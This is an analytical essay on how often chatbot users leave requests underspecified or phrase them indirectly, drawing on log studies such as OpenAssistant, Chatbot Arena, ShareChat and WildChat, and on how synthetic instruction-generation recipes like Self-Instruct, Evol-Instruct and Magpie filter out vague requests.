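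With 600 queries, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the size of the sample is not the main problem. The classifier is. Herlihy and colleagues tested it on 1,200 queries made from templates, which asked for a film, a gift or a house plant and could state up to four preferences. By their rule, a query that stated at most one preference was critically underspecified, and one that stated all of them was sufficient. GPT-4 chose the right label 62 percent of the time. Half of the test queries were sufficient, so a classifier that always gave that label would have scored 50 percent. It did worst on the label that matters most here:

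| Type of request | Critically underspecified queries | Share that GPT-4 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 62 | 37% |
| House plants | 41 | 10% |
| Films | 99 | 1% |
| All | 202 | 14% |

It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4 missed most of the bad cases in OpenAssistant too, and that the true share is much higher than 23 percent. But the numbers don't allow this. Let *π* be the true share of critically underspecified queries, *s* the share of them that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other queries that it flags by mistake. Then

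share flagged = *s* × *π* + *f* × (1 − *π*).

In the template test, *s* was 0.14 and *f* works out to about 0.02. With those error rates, GPT-4 would have flagged only 14 percent of the OpenAssistant queries even if all of them had been critically underspecified. It flagged more than 23 percent, so it must have behaved differently on real queries than on the templates. The test therefore can't be used to correct the estimate, or even to tell whether it is too high or too low.

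GPT-4's labels may also have been more sensible than the rule's. The rule counts a request for a horror film with no further details as critically underspecified, but most people could suggest a decent horror film. Choosing a gift for someone when all you know is that they like books is harder, and GPT-4 was much more likely to flag requests like that.

The real queries it flagged leave out different kinds of information. One asks for up-and-coming YouTube channels on science and technology that the user has "probably not heard of". An assistant can't know which channels the user has heard of, but ten lesser-known ones would probably do. In another, the user writes that a friend barely talks to them anymore and that they don't know why. The user could say more about the friendship, but they can't supply the most important missing fact, which is the friend's reason.

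Two features of the sample probably push the estimate down. Excluding queries of one or two words removes some of the least complete ones. Many OpenAssistant contributors also had experience with prompting, and Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that novices would leave out more. They say checking the classifiers against human judgments is an important next step.

Some later work treats the question as settled. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) write that studies of conversation logs have confirmed that underspecification is prevalent, but they cite only the study by Herlihy and colleagues. The claim may well be true, but the evidence they cite for it is GPT-4's assessment of 600 prompts from a corpus in which volunteers wrote both sides of the conversation.

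### Counts from benchmark queries

The other 2024 study, by Malaviya and colleagues, covers 3,580 queries, which GPT-4o sorted into five overlapping types.

| Type | Meaning | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Lacks information essential to an answer | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous | Has more than one reading | "What is a transformer?" | 1.87% |
| Subjective | The answer depends on opinions or values | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.69% |
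| Open-ended | Allows many detailed answers | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.17% |
| Closed-ended | Needs a short, specific answer | "What is the capital of France?" | 27.46% |

Only the first type clearly fits this section's question. The user who asks about the best team hasn't said which league they mean, and the answer depends on it. The user who asks about philosophers has left out nothing they could easily supply.

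The labels are somewhat noisy. GPT-4o was told that open-ended queries lack a single concise answer and closed-ended ones require a concise answer, so hardly any query should get both labels. But the two shares add up to 103.6 percent, so at least 3.6 percent of the queries got both. That is nearly twice the share that GPT-4o called ambiguous, so I would not rely much on the 1.87 percent figure.

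The queries also came only partly from ordinary users. Of the 3,580 queries, 2,500 came from Chatbot Arena, where visitors type whatever they like. Another 645 came from AlpacaEval, a test set drawn from several earlier collections of instructions. The remaining 435 came from three sources: ExpertQA, a set of questions that specialists wrote in their own fields; KIWI, a set of writing instructions for answering research questions; and MT-Bench, a short list of questions that researchers wrote to test chatbots.

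Malaviya and colleagues report one rate for the whole pool, 18 percent, but the totals limit how high the rate for Chatbot Arena could be. About 654 queries were incomplete. If all of them came from Chatbot Arena, the rate there would be 654 / 2,500, or 26 percent. Any incomplete queries in the other four datasets would lower that figure. Experts and benchmark designers presumably try to write questions that stand on their own, so I expect the rate for Chatbot Arena to be between 18 and 26 percent.

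Malaviya and colleagues also ran a much looser test on the same queries. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether it would help to know more about the user or the purpose of the query before answering. All three answered yes for 1,881 queries, or 53 percent. The instructions to the models included the example "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?" Nothing essential is missing from that question, but a good answer for a child differs from one for a medical student.

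The rate for the same queries is 18 percent if the missing information has to be essential and 53 percent if it only has to be useful. The second figure could have been higher, because a query was excluded if even one model's judgment differed.

For 154 of the study's 1,881 queries, human annotators judged whether the models' follow-up questions were important. All three models had already labeled these questions important, and a majority of annotators agreed in about 76 percent of cases.

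### What the 34 percent figure measures

Herlihy and Malaviya had to guess what users wanted. A better method would be to give people a known task, let them put it to a chatbot in their own words, and see what they leave out. Laban and colleagues describe a study that seems to do this. In their account, hired annotators were asked to reproduce fully specified instructions through a chat interface, and they revealed the whole instruction only 34 percent of the time.

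The original study, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), had a different aim, which was to test whether a model's score on a standard exam predicts how well people do when they use the model for help. The researchers took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. For the main study, they recruited 650 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each participant worked through nine questions with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

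The participants had to send the chatbot at least one serious message for each question, but could otherwise use it as they liked. Nobody told them to reproduce the questions. Half of them tried each question on their own before using the chatbot.

Chang and colleagues then asked how often a conversation looked like the benchmark itself. To count, it had to meet three conditions:

- the user's first real message restated the question almost exactly
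- the chatbot responded with an answer
- the user submitted that answer

Thirty-four percent of the conversations met all three conditions. The share that met the first must be at least that high, and is probably a good deal higher, because a conversation also failed the test if the chatbot gave no clear answer or the user rejected the one it gave. For example, if 55 percent of first messages restated the question almost exactly, and the other two conditions held in 62 percent of those conversations, then 0.55 × 0.62 = 34 percent would meet all three. In that hypothetical case, most people would have revealed the whole question in their first message, which is the opposite of what Laban and colleagues conclude.

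A message can also fail the first condition without leaving out anything the answer depends on. For example, someone who has worked out most of a problem alone may ask only about the last step. That question differs from the one in the exam, but it can still include everything needed to answer it.

Chang and colleagues offer good evidence that omissions cause some failures. They looked at conversations in which the participant ended up with the wrong answer to a question that the model, by itself, answered correctly in 50 out of 50 attempts. In 69 percent of these conversations with GPT-4o, and 58 percent of those with Llama, the participant's first message was not a near-exact restatement of the question. Often the participant had asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out critical information from a mathematics problem. Omissions are probably more common in these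 conversations than in the rest, though, because these all ended in a wrong answer.

The researchers also turned off copying and pasting, partly to stop participants from pasting in the whole question. They reasoned that a real user normally has the question in their head and nothing to paste. That's true of many users, but a student with a homework problem on the screen would paste it and leave nothing out. Because the participants had to type, they had more reason than that student to shorten the problem. Unlike most users with a question in their head, though, they could check the full text for anything they had missed.

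Even so, *ChatBench* shows people pursuing a known goal in their own words. Its conversations are public, so a researcher could compare each first message with the exam question and count the missing details.

### Why the estimates differ

Side by side, the figures look like this. The last one is my own upper limit, which follows from the 34 percent.

| Queries | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
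| 600 from OpenAssistant | A good answer is difficult without the missing information | More than 23% |
| 3,580 from five benchmarks | Essential information is missing | 18% |
| The same 3,580 | Three models all say that more context would help | 53% |
| Conversations about 396 exam questions | The first message does not closely restate the question | At most 66% |

Most of the range comes from differences in the threshold. The two strictest tests, in the first two rows, give fairly similar results, which is mildly reassuring. But both used OpenAI models as judges, so the results may agree partly because those models label in similar ways.

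A better judge would not solve the whole problem, because the log doesn't record the user's goal. In one query from the benchmark sample, a user asks for a five-day holiday itinerary in Switzerland, starting from Basel. The models flagged the user's budget, preferred activities and travelling companions as missing. A user who only wants a rough idea of what fits into five days doesn't need to supply any of this. A user in a wheelchair needs step-free routes, but an annotator couldn't tell that from the request. Annotators who judge from the text alone therefore count gaps that the user doesn't care about and miss requirements that the user forgot to mention. There is no reason to expect these two kinds of error to cancel out.

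The opposite problem arises when the assistant has more information than the annotator. A programmer who tells a coding agent to "fix the failing test" has not said which test is failing or why, but the agent can run the tests to find out. An annotator without the project files would probably mark the request as incomplete. The same problem arises when an assistant remembers earlier conversations or can open the user's documents.

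The 2024 figures are therefore best treated as historical. They describe requests to chatbots that mostly had only the conversation to work from, and the models that judged those requests are now several generations old. If people now type less because assistants can supply more of the missing information, recent messages may look less complete in a log even though the assistant has most of what it needs. A new count for coding agents would have to include the files the agent could read and, preferably, the user's own account of what they had wanted, collected soon after the request.

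## How often do chatbot users phrase requests indirectly?

By one count, 42 percent of the requests in publicly shared ChatGPT conversations from 2025 were indirect. Under an older scheme, which linguists use for requests between people, the share in the same conversations could be as low as 13 percent. Unlike the older scheme, the newer count treats "I need this song translated" and "translate song" as indirect. Questions such as "Can you translate this?", a standard polite form between people, made up only about 5 percent of requests.

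### Two thousand prompts, two years apart

*How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. All came from the ChatGPT part of ShareChat, a corpus of conversations that users published themselves. Of these, 462 from 2023 and 417 from 2025 opened a conversation, and the rest were follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the prompts, GPT 5.5 made a second pass, and Šekrst and Karlić then checked every label against rules they had settled using a smaller, hand-labelled set.

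About 98 percent of the prompts asked for something, and the rest were greetings, thanks and similar remarks. Šekrst and Karlić sorted the requests by form. Most of their examples are requests to translate a song. The percentages below are shares of all requests in that year.

| Form | Example | Label | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | "Translate the song." | Direct | 34.1% | 28.0% |
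| Explicit act of asking | "I ask you to translate the song." | Direct | 0% | 0% |
| Question seeking information | "Who wrote this song" | Direct | 32.3% | 31.4% |
| Statement | "I need this song translated." | Indirect | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| Question seeking a task | "Can you translate this song?" | Indirect | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Fragment | "translate song" | Indirect | 4.3% | 9.0% |
| Raw input | The lyrics, with no instruction | Indirect | 3.9% | 7.6% |

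The combined share of the four indirect forms rose from 34.3 to 41.7 percent. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a change of about 4 points, so the rise is probably real for this corpus. Over the same period, the share of requests with a politeness marker such as "please" or "thank you" fell from 16.2 to 10.9 percent.

People became more indirect and less polite at the same time, although politeness is supposed to be the main reason for indirectness. All the net growth in indirect requests was in the forms that take the least typing. In the table, fragments and raw input rose from 8.2 to 16.7 percent of requests, while statements and "Can you" questions together fell from 26.1 to 25.0 percent.

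The labelling rules count "could you" and "would you" as politeness markers, so the fall in markers overlaps with the fall in "Can you" questions. The 2025 sample has 32 fewer questions seeking a task and 51 fewer requests with a marker, and some of the same prompts may account for both drops.

### Is a fragment indirect?

Linguists usually sort requests by how much the hearer has to infer, as Indiana University's *Requests* explains. Calling "translate song" indirect is strange by that standard, because the phrase names the action and the object and lacks only an article.

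*Students Writing Emails to Faculty* (Biesenbach-Lucas, 2007) applies the classical scheme of Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper to 533 emails from graduate students to one professor. Fragments such as "Any comments?" and statements of need such as "I will need an extension" counted as direct. Questions such as "Could I meet with you next Tuesday?" counted as conventionally indirect. "Attached is a draft of my grammar lesson plan" counted as a hint, because the professor has to infer that the student wants feedback. Pasting lyrics into a chatbot without comment is closest to a hint.

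If the ChatGPT prompts are sorted this way, only two of the four indirect forms remain indirect:

- **2023:** 83 "Can you" questions + 38 raw inputs = 121 of 977 requests, or 12.4 percent
- **2025:** 51 "Can you" questions + 75 raw inputs = 126 of 984 requests, or 12.8 percent

Indirectness hardly changed on this count. But these figures are minimums, because they count every statement as a statement of need. Some must be hints, such as "This paragraph is far too long", and the published totals don't separate the two. If every statement were a hint, the shares would be 30.0 and 32.6 percent.

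Statements of need are also hard to tell apart from hints. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) classes "I wish we had some fresh air" as a strong hint that someone should open the window. "I want some fresh air" means nearly the same thing, but an annotator could reasonably call it a statement of want.

How researchers code statements of want and need can reverse a result. Biesenbach-Lucas describes an earlier study that applied two versions of the coding scheme to the same student emails. When statements of want and need were coded as direct, most requests for appointments and feedback were direct. When statements of want were coded as indirect and statements of need as hints, as other researchers do, most requests of every type were indirect.

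### Leaving the action unnamed

Šekrst and Karlić also recorded whether each request names the action the user wants, as "Summarize this article" does but "Here's the song" does not. They excluded questions seeking information, where the distinction makes little sense, leaving 661 task requests from 2023 and 675 from 2025. The share that did not name the action rose from 37.1 to 52.0 percent, the largest change in the study.

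Many of these requests are very direct. "Continue" and "Try again" are imperatives, but Šekrst and Karlić give them as examples of requests with an unnamed action, because the assistant has to look back to see what to continue or try. They also imagine a user who would have typed "translate this to English" in 2023 and now types "to English". If the earlier messages make the task obvious, the assistant has all the information it needs to answer well.

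Opening messages are a better test because they have no earlier messages to rely on. Among these, the unnamed share rose from 32.4 to 44.6 percent. The samples are small (296 and 251 requests), so the true rise could plausibly be from 4 to 20 percentage points.

Follow-ups also grew from 55 to 63 percent of task requests. This increase accounts for very little of the overall trend, although Šekrst and Karlić suggest that it amplified the trend. With the 2023 mix of openings and follow-ups, the 2025 figure would have been 51.1 percent instead of 52.0.

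Fragments and pasted text explain at most part of the trend. Even if all of them left the action unnamed, the share of the remaining task requests that leave it unnamed would still have risen from 28 to 37 percent.

Requests that don't name an action are often still clear, though. A programmer who pastes an error message with no instruction almost certainly wants to know what is wrong and how to fix it. Someone who types "Write me a cover letter" has named the action but not the job, the employer or their own experience. Only the first request counts towards the trend, although the second is much harder to answer well. The rise to 52 percent therefore doesn't show that critically underspecified requests have become more common.

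### Did users change, or did different people arrive?

Far more people used ChatGPT in 2025 than in 2023. Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that they can't tell whether existing users changed their habits or newcomers brought different ones.

Their preliminary sample of prompts from Reddit forums about prompting showed the opposite pattern on the same measures, which makes the second possibility more serious. People probably post prompts they have worked on, so the sample may exaggerate how carefully these users normally write. But if enthusiasts do write fuller prompts and made up a larger share of ChatGPT's early users, the average prompt would become less full as other people joined.

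A hypothetical example shows that a change in who uses chatbots could be enough to explain the change in the data. Suppose enthusiasts leave the action unnamed in 20 percent of their requests for tasks, and other people do so in 55 percent. If enthusiasts fall from half of all users to a tenth, the overall share rises from 37.5 percent to 51.5 percent, even though nobody changes how they write. That rise is almost exactly the change in the data.

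Šekrst and Karlić describe the people in their sample as non-professional users, but they infer this from how ShareChat was assembled and don't report checking who wrote the prompts. Published conversations may also differ from private ones. The sample is entirely in English, so it provides no evidence about languages such as Japanese and Korean, which mark politeness in their grammar.

### What the same users do over time

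In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025) could follow individual users because the WildChat log groups conversations by user. They started with 317,373 opening messages and first used a language model fine-tuned for the task to separate requests from simple factual questions, such as who the third US president was, because answering those takes little more than a lookup.

The model also assigned every word of each request to one of four parts:

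- **Request:** what the user wants done
- **Context:** supporting information, including any text the assistant should work on
- **Role:** a part the assistant should play
- **Expression:** the remaining words, which hold the request together

The message "You are a careers adviser. I'm applying to a museum and I'd like you to shorten my letter" contains a role ("a careers adviser"), a context ("applying to a museum") and a request ("shorten my letter"). The remaining words, "You are", "I'm" and "and I'd like you to", are expression and could be reused with an unrelated task.

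After the labelling, Zhu and colleagues removed the factual questions and near-duplicates, leaving 211,414 requests from 18,964 users. They applied the same method to requests between Wikipedia editors and between users of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. Expression made up a smaller share of the text in chatbot requests than in requests between people, and it was less varied. This is partly because chatbot users often type bare commands, such as "Write an article about jogging." But the difference remained when the researchers compared only messages with conversational wording, such as "I", "you" or a greeting.

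This is reasonable evidence that people use less social wording with a chatbot, though the first measure has a weakness. If a user adds "Could you please summarize this for me?" to a 2,000-word article, the request is polite, but the polite wording is a tiny share of the message. This weakness affects the result for variety less.

To study change over time, Zhu and colleagues selected 2,092 long-term users, who had each started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. They compared these users' first requests with their twentieth, for those who had that many conversations. At first, most messages contained only one or two requests. By the twentieth conversation, such messages were much less common, though still a major type, and more messages combined a request with context. They reported the results as density maps without percentages, so it is hard to say how large the shift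 was.

As users gained experience, they also worded each new request more like their previous one. Zhu and colleagues found no support for the opposite possibility, that experienced users would become more casual and less consistent because they had learned what the model could handle.

### How people can say less and supply more

These long-term users supplied more context over time, while the ChatGPT sample shows people specifying less. The two trends can coexist because one concerns background and the other concerns the instruction. Consider two requests from the applicant with the museum letter:

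| What the user types | Names the action? | Supplies context? |
|---|---|---|
| "Write me a cover letter for a museum job." | Yes | Hardly any |
| The advertisement and an old letter, followed by "200 words" | No | A great deal |

A user who moved from the first kind of request to the second would contribute to both trends. The second is blunter, more indirect under Šekrst and Karlić's rules, and much easier to answer well. In a similar real example from Zhu and colleagues, a user typed "2 page summary" and pasted in an article.

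Pasted articles and letters count as context, so users who provide more context aren't necessarily explaining more about themselves or what they want. Someone who asks for proofreading, for example, has to supply a text. The long-term users may have begun by asking for poems to see what the chatbot could do, then brought their own documents once they trusted it. In that case, they would have provided more context because their tasks changed, even if they phrased their requests the same way.

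The two studies also cover different parts of the conversation. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reports that users' messages tend to become shorter and simpler after the first one, probably because people write the first one more carefully. Zhu and colleagues included only first messages, while more than half of the ChatGPT sample consists of follow-ups. This can't fully explain why the results differ, since first messages in the ChatGPT sample also became less explicit. But the WildChat data end in May 2024, so they can't show whether experienced users kept adding context after that.

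### Thirty people and a cooking assistant

*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) examined how politely people wrote to an assistant during a single task. It used 30 conversations from an earlier Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which British and American participants followed a recipe step by step through a chat interface while a person played the assistant.

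A linguist labelled each message for features such as commands, hints, thanks and praise. An algorithm then grouped the participants by how often they used each one:

| Group | People | Typical message |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-polite | 1 | "I'm ready for the next step" |
| Polite and engaged | 7 | "Thanks, next step please" |
| Engagement-seeking | 6 | "Do I need to remove the zest?" |
| Hyper-efficient | 16 | "next" |

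Just over half the participants were in the most clipped group, called hyper-efficient, and only one was in the group that made the most social effort. The sample is small, and Elsweiler and colleagues describe it as unrepresentative. The grouping also used raw counts, so participants who typed very little could be placed in the hyper-efficient group just because they had few messages in which to say thank you. A language model played the user in the study's other 18,000 conversations, so they are not evidence of how people write.

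Elsweiler and colleagues class "Next step" as a request that states the wanted action directly, whereas Šekrst and Karlić treat fragments as indirect. The direct label seems right when someone is cooking, because the recipe is on the screen and the meaning is clear.

The cooking study also shows how hard fragments are to label. A second linguist recoded six of the conversations, and agreement was good overall, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For direct requests it was only 0.39. The data had just six direct requests, and the linguists disagreed about whether "start" was a command or a fragment.

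Šekrst and Karlić did not calculate agreement between annotators, reasoning that they are trained linguists and their scheme follows established conventions. But "translate song" poses the same problem as "start". If annotators can't reliably separate commands from fragments, it is safer to add the two together. Their combined share was 38.4 percent of requests in 2023 and 37.1 percent in 2025, so commands may have become shorter without becoming much rarer. The rise in raw input, from 3.9 to 7.6 percent, doesn't depend on this distinction.

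### Politeness or economy?

Polite questions are rare with chatbots, as the politeness account predicts. Only 5.2 percent of requests in the 2025 sample were of the "Can you" type, whereas conventionally indirect requests were the largest group in every population that Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper studied. Indirect requests also dominated a much smaller sample of speech in Ueda's *A Corpus-Based Study of Japanese EFL Learners' Request Strategies*, where only one of 29 requests was direct when five native English speakers role-played a customer asking a reluctant shop assistant for a refund or exchange.

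Chatbot users and disgruntled customers want different things, so a comparison within one setting is more informative. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages to human customer service agents with messages to chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5 percent higher on politeness and 5.3 percent higher on grammar. Scores for useful detail and for clarity differed by half a percent, which could easily be due to chance.

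This suggests that customers are less polite to a chatbot but give it about as much information as they would give a person. However, a language model may be better at detecting a missing "please" than a missing order number. Zhang and Yu also don't report randomly assigning customers to a person or a chatbot, so the two groups may have had different problems.

About one request in nine in the 2025 sample still had some marker of politeness. This fits the explanation that people are polite out of habit, as in the experiments where they kept ordering politely from a robot that took them literally. Elsweiler and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to say they were polite to more advanced AI systems. In the logs, however, politeness markers became rarer as the models improved, though people's descriptions of their own manners may not match what they type.

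Loss of politeness can't explain the whole pattern. A user who drops "Could you" from "Could you translate this?" is left with a full command, so full commands should have become more common. Instead, they fell by 6 points, while fragments and pasted text doubled. Saving effort explains this better, and it also explains the growth in requests that don't name an action, if users have noticed that models can work out what they want. Šekrst and Karlić favour that explanation, but a change in who uses ChatGPT would fit their data equally well.

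People also leave out the action they want when writing to other people. In the student emails, native speakers asking for feedback used hints such as "attached is a draft" more often than conventional polite questions, even though they were writing to a professor. Biesenbach-Lucas suggests that they expected the professor to understand the request from context. Such hints are rare in studies that ask people to write a request for an imagined scene, perhaps because the instructions explicitly call for a request. The low share of hints in the cross-cultural study is therefore a poor baseline for pasted text in chatbot logs.

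Short complaints such as "too long" would best test the two explanations, but none of these studies counts them separately. In the cooking study, hints were mostly longer than the alternative and came mainly from the politer participants, who wrote "I'm ready for the next step" where others wrote "next". They seem to have hinted more to be polite than to save words. Šekrst and Karlić have published their annotated prompts, so another researcher could count the short complaints and check whether they became more common.

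For synthetic data, the mixture of forms matters more than the total share of indirect requests. In a dataset that matched the 2025 sample, about one request in six would be a fragment or pasted text with no instruction. A generator that made requests indirect by adding "Could you please" could match the total share and still produce requests very unlike those in these logs.

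## How are synthetic instructions made, and where do vague requests drop out?

Most published recipes discourage or filter out vague requests, usually both when a model writes the requests and when a model rates them. Some vague requests still get through, and one well-documented filter discards fewer than 1% of all requests.

### Extending a list of tasks

Many later recipes build on or react to one from 2022. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. They then repeated four steps:

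1. Show GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool under the line "Come up with a series of tasks" and let it continue the list.
2. Have the model decide whether each new task is a classification task, since these need examples of every label.
3. Have the model write any input the task needs, and then the output.
4. Discard near-duplicates and malformed examples, and add the remaining tasks to the pool.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

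The seeds already differ from what people type to a chatbot. One seed task is "Given the name of an exercise, explain how to do it." This describes a job for a model to do many times, whereas a person would just ask how to do a plank. New tasks tend to copy this style. In *MAGPIE*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) repeated the method with the newer Llama 3 and found that patterns in the seeds largely determined the format of the new instructions.

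In the third step, Self-Instruct has the model invent the input that an instruction refers to, which removes a common omission. Real users sometimes ask for a better version of "the following sentence" and forget to paste it, but the finished synthetic example includes the sentence. About 56 percent of the worked examples have an invented input.

Some generated requests still leave out details. In one, someone wants a new apartment soon but finds all the options expensive, and asks for advice without mentioning a city, a budget or a reason for moving. The answer is to look for a cheaper apartment, negotiate with the landlord or wait. Wang and colleagues list this as a valid example, so their recipe can keep a vague request and pair it with generic advice.

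Removing duplicates has a less obvious effect. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, ignoring any words in between. In its usual form, if the texts have *m* and *n* words and share a sequence of *L* words, then

similarity = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*).

Short polite requests do badly on this test, as these invented pairs show:

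| First request | Second request | Similarity | Keep the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can you translate this?" | "Can you summarize this?" | 6/8 = 0.75 | No |
| "Translate this." | "Summarize this." | 2/4 = 0.50 | Yes |
| "Translate this cover letter into formal French." | "Translate this safety notice into plain German." | 6/14 = 0.43 | Yes |

The requests in the first pair are for different tasks, but three of their four words are the same. The filter would treat the second request as a duplicate because of its polite wording. It would also keep only one copy of a message like "continue", however often real users type it. Removing these messages makes the dataset more varied but prevents it from matching how often people send them.

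Another rule removed examples that had the same input but different outputs. Suppose the instruction is "Improve this" and the input is a cover letter. One output might shorten the letter and another might make it livelier. The rule would discard these examples, although together they would show a model that the request has more than one reasonable answer.

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) used a similar method in *Alpaca* to train a small chat model on 52,000 model-written examples for less than $600. A dataset called *alpaca inst gen* contains copies of a prompt for generating such instructions. The prompt includes a directive to vary the language, for example by mixing questions with commands. It has no directive about statements, fragments or pasted text, which made up 36 percent of requests in the 2025 ChatGPT prompts that Šekrst and Karlić labelled.

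The same prompt requires that a language model "should be able to complete the instruction". The examples show that this is meant to exclude requests for things like pictures and sound. It could also lead the model writing the instructions to avoid requests that nobody could complete without more information, though it's hard to know whether it did.

### Rewriting requests to make them harder

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which rewrites existing requests. The researchers thought people mostly write easy requests, and they wanted harder ones for training. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite Alpaca's 52,000 instructions over four rounds and ended up with 250,000.

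For each rewrite, the program chose one of six prompts at random. One produced a new, rarer request in the same field, and the other five made the existing request more demanding. Two of those five directly targeted vagueness. One was an instruction to add a constraint or requirement, and the other read, "Please replace general concepts with more specific concepts." Each rewrite could add only 10 to 20 words. For example, "Improve this cover letter" might become "Improve this cover letter for a museum archivist post, using no more than 200 words."

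If every rewrite succeeded, the chance of getting at least one of these two prompts in four rounds would be

1 − (4/6)⁴ = 0.80.

A third prompt adds data, such as code or a table, and includes worked demonstrations for the model to copy. Several of them start from the kind of fragment that real users type:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "Shell scp file" | Says that only port 80 is open, shows the failed command and the error, and asks how to set the port |
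| "achieve the SQL query result" | Shows the data, the result wanted and the current query, and asks for a more efficient one |
| "Transformat python code" | Shows a line of Python, gives the type of each variable and asks how to include them in a query |

These demonstrations teach the model to replace a fragment with a complete question. But the prompt for adding constraints can still produce an incomplete request. For example, adding "and make it suit the employer" to a request for a cover letter makes the request depend on missing information if the user hasn't named the employer.

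In *WizardLM*, the researchers also had ChatGPT compare each rewrite with the original, and they discarded the rewrite if both had the same constraints, depth and breadth. A rewrite that only changed "Shorten this letter" to "This letter is too long" would therefore probably be discarded. Evol-Instruct can make requests longer and harder, but it has no way to favor a change from a direct request to an indirect one.

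The researchers also discarded a rewrite if the model's answer contained "sorry" and had fewer than 80 words, because this often meant the model had struggled. If a rewritten request mentioned a letter that wasn't included, and the model replied, "Sorry, I can't see the letter. Could you paste it?", the rule would delete the request along with a good reply.

Evol-Instruct's final dataset combines the original instructions with the rewrites from all four rounds, so about a fifth of it is still Alpaca's short instructions. Any vague requests among them remain, but they make up a smaller share of the data.

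### Starting from a document or an imagined user

Another approach starts with the answer. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took web documents, had a model write a request that each document could answer, and then had the model select the best pairs.

When a model writes a request for an existing document, it can include details that make the document a good fit, even if a person asking about something like museum jobs wouldn't know them in advance. The selection step may further favor detailed requests, because a document may be the obvious answer to a detailed request but is only one of many possible answers to a vague one.

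In persona-based generation, the model first imagines a user, then writes what that user would ask. In principle, this could produce realistic omissions, because the imagined user can have a goal that the request states only in part.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a recipe of this kind in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*. (This is not the Zhu group that followed WildChat users over time.) They began with 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets, which they describe as human-labelled, although a model wrote the user's messages in one of them, UltraChat. Cleaning and removing near-duplicates left 690,000 conversations, from which they kept only the user's first message. A model then scored each message on seven criteria, and the 29,000 with full marks, about 4 percent, became the seeds.

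For each seed, Zhu and colleagues found a related web page and had a model describe who might have sent the request and why. They used the results as examples for a second model, which received a new web page, described a possible user and wrote a request that user might send. They call the final set of a million requests SynthQuestions.

The prompt discourages requests that leave things out. Each request must be "self-contained and answerable without additional resources", include the text of any passages it depends on, and challenge the most capable AI. In one example, the imagined user is a medical researcher who has been reading about the limits of current tests for thyroid cancer. The request names the technique the researcher wants, the type of sample and the main weakness of the current test. A real researcher might write all that, but might also type only "multiplex PCR for thyroid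 samples?"

The instruction to be self-contained doesn't always work. In another example from Zhu and colleagues, a family caregiver asks for a customized cleaning package that meets an elderly relative's "specific needs" and fits their budget, along with a cost-benefit analysis. The request is long, polite and precise about the kind of answer wanted, but it doesn't state the needs, the budget or the prices, which are most of what a good answer depends on.

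### Letting a chat model write the user's message

Magpie, a method by Xu and colleagues, generates instructions without seeds or a prompt about what to write. Chat models receive conversations with markers that show where each message begins and who sent it. Xu and colleagues gave a model only the marker that opens a user's message. Because the model had learned to continue conversations in this format, it wrote a message that a user might send. They then gave it that message as an ordinary request and saved the answer. The two main datasets contain three million exchanges from a small version of Llama 3 and one million from a larger one.

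The model isn't instructed to be clear at this stage, but if its training data contained few vague requests, it will probably write few. Xu and colleagues suggest that models retain an implicit memory of the instructions they were trained on. Llama 3's instruction data is private, so outsiders can't check how many vague requests it contained.

Magpie does produce indirect requests. In one of its examples, a user describes noticing that coffee looks lighter at the surface than deeper down, then asks whether the assistant has ever observed this. The question is literally about the assistant's experience, but the user presumably wants an explanation. In another, the user gives salary figures for 13 new employees and says that a manager wants to know whether their average differs from the national one, but doesn't ask the assistant to do anything.

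Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and SynthQuestions contain only single exchanges, so they can't include short follow-ups such as "make it shorter", which depend on an earlier message. The assistant also can't ask a question and use the answer.

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) introduced UltraChat, an early attempt to generate longer conversations on a large scale. It aimed to cover the full range of what people might discuss with an assistant. Multi-turn conversations make short follow-ups possible, but these follow-ups appear only if the model playing the user writes them.

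Xu and colleagues also made a version of Magpie with two exchanges per conversation. The model sometimes stopped writing as the user, so they added a prompt describing a user who asks an initial question and then "additional related questions". This describes someone who is curious about a subject but leaves out the user who is unhappy with the first answer and types "too long".

### How quality ratings treat vague requests

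After generating the requests, Xu and colleagues had a model rate them for "clarity, specificity, and coherence". The rating prompt defines five levels:

| Rating | Definition, shortened |
|---|---|
| Very poor | "unclear, vague, or incoherent", without essential information |
| Poor | Somewhat unclear or missing important details; "requires significant clarification" |
| Average | Moderately clear; "may require some additional information" |
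| Good | Clear and specific, with enough context to understand what the user intends |
| Excellent | Very clear, with "all the necessary information and context" |

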